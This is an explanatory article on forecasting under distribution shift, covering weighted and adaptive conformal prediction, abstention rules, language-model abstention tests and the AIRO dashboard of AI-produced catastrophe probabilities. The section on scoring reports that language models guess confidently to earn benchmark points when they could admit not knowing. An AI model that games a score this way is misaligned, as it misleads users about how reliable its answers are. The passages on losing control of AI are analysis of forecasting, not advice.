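Large weights can weaken guarantees even when the weights are known. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers inputs that are about 21 times as common among the new cases as in the past. Some guarantees for a particular calibration set depend on the largest weight, which in effect makes the set 21 times smaller, so 99 errors would count as fewer than five.

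If inputs like the new one could never have occurred in the past, the ratio is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed. If a currency crisis changes how borrowers with a given income behave, reweighting past borrowers by income gives a more precise picture only of how they behaved before the crisis.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

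Weights can also reduce the damage from changes that nobody has identified. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the forecaster choose weights between 0 and 1 in advance, for example higher ones for recent cases, while the new case always has a weight of 1. They prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢdᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ)

Here dᵢ is a total variation distance that measures how much the probabilities of the errors would change if the new case and past case i swapped places. It is 0 if the swap would not change these probabilities and 1 if the swap would always be detectable.

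Suppose there are 99 independent past cases with equal weights, and the process changed abruptly before the last 90. Those 90 have dᵢ = 0, and the nine older ones have dᵢ of at most 1. The loss of coverage is therefore at most 9 percentage points, so a 90% interval has at least 81% coverage. But if the new case is the first since the change, the loss could be as much as 99 percentage points, and the bound no longer guarantees any coverage. Barber and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, no other method could guarantee coverage for a case that bears no resemblance to the training data.

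Fading weights speed up the recovery. If each case has 99% of the weight of the one after it, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ once k cases have followed the change. That is 37 points after 100 cases and 5 points after 300. Faster fading reduces the old process's influence sooner but also reduces the effective number of cases. With a factor of 0.9 or less, the total weight of the past never reaches 9, so every 90% interval is infinite.

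The bound describes the worst case, and measured losses are usually much smaller. The table compares ordinary and weighted intervals with a 90% target. In the last four rows, the forecasting model also gave more weight to more relevant cases.

| Test | Ordinary coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Wing noise, changed inputs (Tibshirani and colleagues) | 82.2% | 91.0% |
| Simulated data, two abrupt changes (Barber and colleagues) | 83.5% | 90.6% |
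| Simulated data, gradual drift (Barber and colleagues) | 83.8% | 90.7% |
| Australian electricity transfers (Barber and colleagues) | 85.2% | 89.3% |
| 2020 US election, by county (Barber and colleagues) | 74.3% | 84.0% |

On the electricity data, the weighted intervals were also slightly narrower, because the model had adapted to recent conditions. When Barber and colleagues shuffled the same data into random order, coverage of the ordinary intervals returned to 89.9%, which shows that the shift had caused the earlier loss of coverage.

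The election test comes closest to a forecast for unfamiliar cases. It used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere, with more weight on counties that had similar populations in 2016. Weighting recovered most of the lost coverage but left it six points short. All these figures are averages, which can hide temporary drops. In the simulation with abrupt changes, ordinary coverage averaged 83.5% over the whole run but fell steeply just after each change.

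### Widening the interval after a miss

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the interval as outcomes arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value αₜ that changes after every forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

The term errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. A lower αₜ means a wider interval. With a 90% target and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and a hit raises it by 0.001.

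Suppose αₜ starts at the nominal 0.1 and a crisis makes every new error larger than all the calibration errors, which stay fixed. After 11 straight misses, αₜ is 0.001 and the interval reaches only as far as the largest calibration error. The interval covers everything only after the twelfth miss, which brings αₜ below zero. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their tests, getting below zero takes 23 misses. A larger step would react faster, but the intervals would then swing between too wide and too narrow. Adding new errors to the calibration set also helps, but only after the first one occurs.

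Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of data. In this example, the miss rate over T forecasts differs from 10% by at most 0.91/(0.01T), or 91/T. This bound allows a miss rate of up to 19.1% over 1,000 forecasts, and any miss rate at all over the first 100.

The method can even reach its coverage target without ever giving a useful interval. If the crisis continues and the calibration errors stay fixed, αₜ eventually settles into a cycle of ten forecasts. Nine have infinite intervals, which always contain the outcome, and one has a finite interval that misses it, so coverage is exactly 90%.

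*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it concerns only the average over a stream of cases. Gibbs and Candès note that their bound for long stretches gives no information about coverage at a single time step. They show that coverage is usually close to the target at each step when the process changes slowly, but a novel event may be a large and sudden change. We therefore cannot use long-run coverage to judge an interval for the first such event.

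The method worked well when outcomes arrived often. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and the adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage for all 12, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when fixed intervals failed. But coverage was averaged over 500 trading days, so ten straight misses at the start of the crisis would have lowered it by only two points. The method also needs each outcome before the next forecast, so late outcomes delay its corrections, just as they delay the lender's monitor described earlier.

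### Tests on time series and language models

*Foundation models for time series forecasting* (Achour, Bouher and colleagues, 2025) tested the pretrained models Chronos, TimesFM and Lag-Llama and found that they gave more reliable prediction intervals than conventional models when data were limited. Pretrained models can forecast a new series without further training, so most of its data can be used for calibration. Series in one of the paper's four datasets had only 66 months of data. Training a conventional model on 80% of such a series leaves about 13 errors for calibration, so a 90% interval has to use the largest of them. Using a pretrained model solves this shortage of errors, but it doesn't make old errors representative of a different future.

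The same disruption can affect similar predictors very differently. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight classification tasks in a supply chain through the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. For a classifier, conformal prediction gives a set of options instead of an interval, and coverage is how often the set includes the right one. Coverage fell by under 1% on some tasks and by over 70% on others. Three standard shift detectors detected a shift on all eight tasks, but the size of their signals barely correlated with the drop in coverage (at most 0.19). On the tasks where coverage fell most, the classifiers became more confident.

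The study suggests that a model's heavy reliance on its most important feature is a warning sign developers can check for beforehand. This is plausible, because such a model has little other information to use when that feature stops being informative. But eight tasks from one supply chain are too few to establish it.

The evidence for language models is mixed. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gave more weight to calibration questions whose text resembled the new question. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, this achieved better coverage than the ordinary method when the subject changed. This form of analogue matching depends on whether similar wording implies similar errors. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that the ordinary method stayed roughly on target in detecting false statements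 by language models, even when the mix of subjects changed. However, its results varied more from test to test than those of an adaptive version, so they could again be good on average but poor on some mixes.

Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) examines what happens when a company calibrates a model under one configuration and runs it under another. For example, the company might store the model's parameters less precisely to save memory, or change the temperature at which the model generates answers. Either change can alter the model's errors and break exchangeability. In the paper's experiments, across eight models, four benchmarks and 12 configurations, tests that used the same configuration for calibration and evaluation could substantially overstate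 coverage in real use, though the effect varied between models and datasets. Developers can avoid this loss by recalibrating whenever they change the configuration, which is much easier than preparing for an unprecedented event.

### Buying protection with an assumption

A forecaster who assumes a limit on the shift can still get a guarantee. Suppose the calibration errors all come from one distribution, the new error comes from another, and the total variation distance between the two is at most 0.05. An interval's coverage can then fall by at most five percentage points, so a 95% interval keeps at least 90% coverage on the first new case. Gibbs and Candès describe a similar method by Cauchois and colleagues (2020) that uses a different measure of distance.

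Protecting against larger shifts quickly widens the interval. If the distance may be as large as 0.09, the forecaster needs a 99% interval. If it may exceed 0.1, no finite interval is enough, because more than a tenth of the new errors could be arbitrarily large. The calibration errors all come from before the shift, so the forecaster can't use them to tell which limit is right.

Knowledge of the subject sometimes puts a limit on the possible values. Turnout can't exceed the number of registered voters, for example, so an interval from zero to that number will contain the turnout in any election. Such an interval is rarely informative, but narrowing it requires some reason to believe that the next election will resemble earlier ones.

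## Deciding when to withhold a prediction

A forecaster who can't justify a useful interval can abstain, which means withholding the prediction. Abstaining has drawbacks too. A lender who passes an application to a loan officer pays for the officer's time, and people who get no flood forecast still have to decide whether to leave their homes. Whether to abstain depends on how these drawbacks compare with the expected harm from a wrong prediction.

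### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs E and an abstention costs A. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs (1 − p)E on average. The predictor should therefore answer only if

(1 − p)E < A, which is the same as p > 1 − A/E

Under Chow's rule (1970), if an error is penalized 10 times as heavily as an abstention, a predictor should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for yes-or-no questions. If an abstention is penalized a fifth as heavily as an error, the predictor should answer "yes" above 80%, answer "no" below 20%, and abstain in between. The decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so a badly calibrated predictor can still abstain correctly, as long as the miscalibration doesn't move its confidence across a threshold.

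*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of the rule in which the penalty for abstaining can differ from case to case. When forecasting a quantity, a common penalty for error is the squared error, whose expected value is the variance if the forecast is the mean. The forecaster should then answer only if the variance is below the penalty for abstaining. In the earlier example of three networks forecasting a bearing's life, each network had a variance of 36, but the ensemble's variance was 102.7 because the networks disagreed. If abstaining carries the same penalty as an error of ten weeks, or 100, a forecaster with one network would answer and a forecaster with all three would abstain.

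### What inflated confidence costs

Chow's rule requires the true probability of being right, and a predictor's confidence can be far from it on novel cases. The earlier test set has 950 familiar cases, with confidence and accuracy both at 95%, and 50 novel ones, with 98% confidence and 55% accuracy. All 1,000 cases pass the 90% threshold, so the predictor answers all of them. It makes 47.5 errors on the familiar cases and 22.5 on the novel ones, for a total penalty of 700.

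With a novelty flag that catches 80% of novel cases and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, the predictor abstains on 40 novel cases and 47.5 familiar ones, for a penalty of 87.5. Errors on the remaining cases add about 496, bringing the total to about 584. The table compares this flag with a stricter one and a perfect one, and also shows the penalties when only 5 cases in 1,000 are novel.

| Policy | Cost with 50 novel cases | Cost with 5 novel cases |
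|---|---|---|
| Answer whenever confidence exceeds 90% | 700 | 520 |
| Flag that catches 80%, with 5% false alarms | 584 | 531 |
| Flag that catches 50%, with 1% false alarms | 617 | 516 |
| Perfect flag | 525 | 503 |

With only 5 novel cases, the first flag increases the total loss. Abstaining on a novel case reduces the loss by 3.5, because answering it would add 4.5 on average, while abstaining on a familiar case increases the loss by 0.5. The flag reduces the total loss only when more than about nine cases in 1,000 are novel. Below that rate, the developer needs a stricter flag.

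The developer would reach the same decision by applying Chow's rule to the predictor's real accuracy on the flagged cases. With 50 novel cases, the predictor should abstain because it would be right on 77% of the flagged cases. With 5, it should answer because most of the flagged cases are familiar and it would be right on 92% of them.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for when some cases are hard and others are novel. It adds a term for the chance of an error on a familiar case to a term for the evidence that the case is novel. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) arrives at a rule of the same form, which reduces to the ordinary one when no cases are novel. With the costs in our example, the predictor should abstain when

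10 × (1 − p) + 3.5 × (odds that the case is novel) > 1

For a confidence of 95%, this means abstaining when the probability of novelty exceeds 12.5%, or odds of 1 to 7. That probability depends on how common novel cases are, as well as on how strange the case looks. If 50 cases in 1,000 are novel, the predictor should abstain on inputs that are at least 2.7 times as common among novel cases as among familiar ones. If only 5 are novel, the ratio has to be at least 28. The first flag goes off in 80% of novel cases and 5% of familiar ones, a ratio of 16, so its alarm is enough reason to abstain when 50 cases in 1,000 are novel but not when only 5 are.

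Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that any fixed confidence threshold can fail badly when the true outcome may be missing from the list of options. In the earlier example, a classifier with only the options "cat" and "dog" gave "dog" a probability of 90% when the true chance was 45%. Suppose it gives its answer for another picture a probability of 80%, and that picture certainly shows a cat or a dog. A threshold of 85% would accept the first answer and reject the second, although the second is far more likely to be right.

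Their rule is hard to use mainly because it requires the distribution of novel cases, which nobody knows in advance. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest substituting an existing novelty score, or estimating the ratio from unlabelled data that contain some novel cases, but the rule's performance then depends on the quality of that score or estimate.

### Risk-coverage curves

A developer who can't quantify the harm from errors and abstentions can plot a risk-coverage curve instead. Coverage here means the share of cases that the predictor answers, not the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The developer ranks the cases by confidence and calculates the risk for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. A good ranking gives a low risk at low coverage, because the predictor first withholds the answers that are most likely to be wrong.

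In our example, risk falls as coverage increases, because the novel cases have the highest confidence. A predictor that answers only the 5% of cases with the highest confidence is wrong 45% of the time. The risk is 9% at 50% coverage and 7% at full coverage, so raising the confidence threshold makes the answers less reliable. Ranking cases by a perfect novelty score instead would reduce the risk to 5% at 95% coverage.

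A threshold that works on one mix of cases can also fail on another. With 5% novel cases, the first flag gives 91% coverage and 5.4% risk. With 30% novel cases, the same predictor and flag give 72.5% coverage and 8.3% risk. Abstentions rise from about 88 to 275 per 1,000 cases, which matters if people have to review them.

Conformal prediction offers a way to set the threshold with a guarantee. The developer chooses the lowest confidence threshold for which

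(calibration cases answered wrongly + 1) / (calibration cases + 1) ≤ α

If the limit on wrong answers is 5% and there are 199 calibration cases, the predictor may answer at most nine of those cases wrongly. It then has at most a 5% chance of answering the next case wrongly, provided that case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. The 5% is a share of all cases, including those on which the predictor abstains, so a predictor that answers one case in ten and gets half of its answers wrong would still meet the limit.

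### How well language models abstain

A language model can abstain by writing that it doesn't know. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test of whether models abstain on the right questions when the subject changes. They trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on a mix of these and questions from five other datasets. When they required 80% of its answers to be right, the model could answer 48% of the questions by using its own probabilities to decide when to abstain. A separate classifier, trained to predict the model's errors, raised this to 56%. The classifier needed examples of the model's behaviour on unfamiliar questions, but these didn't have to come from the dataset used in the test. The method of Zollo and colleagues, described earlier, is a more recent attempt at the same problem.

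Models also have to recognize questions that nobody can answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. A carefully written instruction helped, but didn't solve the problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

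Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, found that long reasoning can reduce accuracy on questions with no settled basis for an answer, such as one-off forecasts, invented scenarios and open-ended dilemmas. Seven models answered 45 questions, including controls with definite answers, at five lengths of reasoning. Longer reasoning cut accuracy on the unsettled questions by 17.3 percentage points (95% interval 7.7 to 25.5), with no such loss on the controls. The effect was clear in the larger open models, weaker in the two frontier systems and absent or reversed in the two smallest models.

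Bogdan fixed the main hypothesis and the criteria for success before collecting the data, which makes the result more credible. But the result comes from a single-author preprint, and accuracy is hard to define for a dilemma with no agreed solution. The result suggests that, for one-off forecasts, asking a model to think longer is a poor substitute for letting it abstain.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

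Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess partly because most benchmarks reward it. A benchmark that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know" makes any guess at least as good as abstaining. They propose telling the model that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and then scoring it accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

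p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. These are the costs from our example with one point added to each outcome, so the proposal amounts to Chow's rule with the costs written into the question.

OpenAI's summary of the paper gives results for two models whose ranking depends on how wrong answers are scored. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, the older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. If only right answers count, o4-mini ranks higher. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

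The proposal has a commercial drawback, since customers may prefer an assistant that always answers. The scoring removes a reason to guess, but it relies on the model's own confidence and doesn't identify which events are novel. A model that is 98% confident about novel events but right about them 55% of the time would still answer when the confidence target is 90%. If the test contains few novel events, the penalties for wrong answers about them would barely affect the model's score.

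Forecasting questions raise a further problem because a forecaster can already express doubt by answering 50%. If abstaining is scored as a Brier score of 0.25, it has no advantage over a 50% forecast. If it is scored as 0.20, a calibrated forecaster should abstain whenever the probability is between about 28% and 72%. But this would include a coin toss, where 50% is the right answer. A test would have to include events that look alike but differ in how much anyone could know about them in order to reward a forecaster for recognizing that an event has no base rate.

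### Putting a number on catastrophe

Researchers disagree about whether forecasters should abstain on some events. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophes, defined as events that kill at least 10% of the world's population. The forecast is the median of those from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the dashboard runs weekly, and each model does its own web research and gives a short rationale.

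The table compares the forecasts of 10 September with those of the institute's expert panel, which answered similar questions in May and June.

| Period | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

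One argument for publishing such numbers is that governments will act, or not act, whether or not anyone forecasts, and an explicit probability is easier to criticize than an unstated one. Fatigue also does not limit how many related questions models can answer, so AIRO covers smaller disasters too, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Tim Harford, in a Financial Times column of 23 September 2026, sees this as an advantage because we can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. AIRO also links risk to AI progress. Conditional on AI capabilities in March 2027 reaching the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 across the ensemble.

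The Forecasting Research Institute bases its trust in the models partly on their results on ForecastBench, where the best system has roughly matched superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such comparisons, expresses doubt that any of the results it examined are conclusive. In one study, a system beat a human crowd with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952, but only after a statistical correction that was applied to the system's probabilities and not to the crowd's. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999.

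AIRO's questions differ from the ordinary ones on which models may match superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that nobody knows how far this skill carries over to questions about the distant future. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind AIRO uses to link risk to AI progress. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Some experts see these misses as one large correlated error rather than a lasting weakness, but either way they are a reason to doubt forecasts about AI.

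Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI, because these forecasts lack any basis that would convince a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, but nobody can learn from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. An astronomer can combine physics with thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and they approve of forecasting AI milestones.

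Without past cases or a theory, they argue, a forecast is a guess, and guesses vary widely. They cite a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave values close to zero. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly argues that we can learn little about the world from predictions this scattered. She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, though that judgment is also a rough forecast.

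AIRO's models disagree much less, with 2050 forecasts ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%, but this isn't strong evidence that they are right. All four models come from two companies, and accurate models tend to share errors. AIRO's models can also find published estimates when they search the web. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that published medians could become anchors for later forecasters, so that estimates would converge without new evidence.

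They argue that a track record can't show who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the first is better by the logarithmic score, and about a trillion by the Brier score.

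These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them equally on most events, and we calculate that roughly 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. Testing only rare events would take even fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, that is good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates the risks, because calibrated forecasts would produce this result only 5% of the time. AIRO's questions about smaller disasters could eventually supply such a test, although many of them would depend on the same developments in AI.

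Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection is that skill at forecasting smaller disasters might not extend to extinction. A cyberattack that costs billions has few relevant features in common with the end of humanity. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that data on asteroids eventually move people with different starting assumptions towards the same estimate. But when a catastrophe has no precedent, forecasters with different theories of how it would happen can continue to disagree after seeing the same data.

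The trend in AIRO's forecasts may be more informative than their level, because a constant bias would not affect the trend. But the ensemble always uses the models that score highest on a capability index, so a forecast can also change because one model has replaced another. The models' forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, and 13 days later Harford reported AIRO's figure as less than 5%. If both figures are right, the forecast fell by more than a sixth in that time.

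### What should follow an abstention

Handing the case to a person is the most common fallback, but people make mistakes too. In our example, we gave each abstention a penalty of 1 and assumed that whoever took over would always be right. Suppose instead that each review still adds a penalty of 1, but reviewers are right on 95% of familiar cases and 75% of novel ones. The total penalty with the first flag then rises from 584 to about 708, slightly more than the total for answering everything. For the flag to be worth using, reviewers would have to be right on about 77% of novel cases. Experts don't always reach that accuracy, as professional forecasts of US inflation in 2021 showed.

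A physical or causal model is a better fallback when the mechanism stays the same. A standard epidemic model, for example, can't predict more infections than there are people, while some language models' forecasts did. But physical models also make errors, as ECMWF's ensemble did when forecasting heat well beyond the record. Many social events have no reliable mechanism to model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of attempts to predict advanced AI from the number of computations in the human brain, which rest on much weaker assumptions than asteroid models and don't address the risk of losing control of AI.

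Giving a wider range is less drastic than withholding the forecast, and it still shows the reader that the forecaster is unsure. But the range may describe the wrong quantity. Harford recounts a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning about a mainframe computer maker that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Even a perfectly accurate forecast might not have helped, because the company hadn't considered that the demand might be for laptops and games consoles. Harford suggests that it needed stories about different futures more than better numbers. Such scenarios can prepare people for something they would otherwise have overlooked, but they don't show how much to spend on each possibility.

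A cautious default, such as closing a road when the flood forecast is unavailable, works best when the precaution costs little compared with the loss it could prevent. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. As with Chow's rule, the exact probability doesn't matter if every credible estimate is on the same side of that threshold. A precaution that costs 0.1% of the loss would be worth taking at any probability in the AI experts' range of 0.25% to 12%, while one that costs 5% of the loss would be worth taking only under the estimates above 5%.

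For the superforecasters whose estimates were close to zero, even the less burdensome precaution might not be worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they expect them to increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that the risk could also be high, and that policies should work in that case too. The objection is fair, because a measure modest enough to justify at a risk of zero may do very little at a risk of 12%, and the claim that restrictions would make things worse is also a forecast about an unprecedented event.
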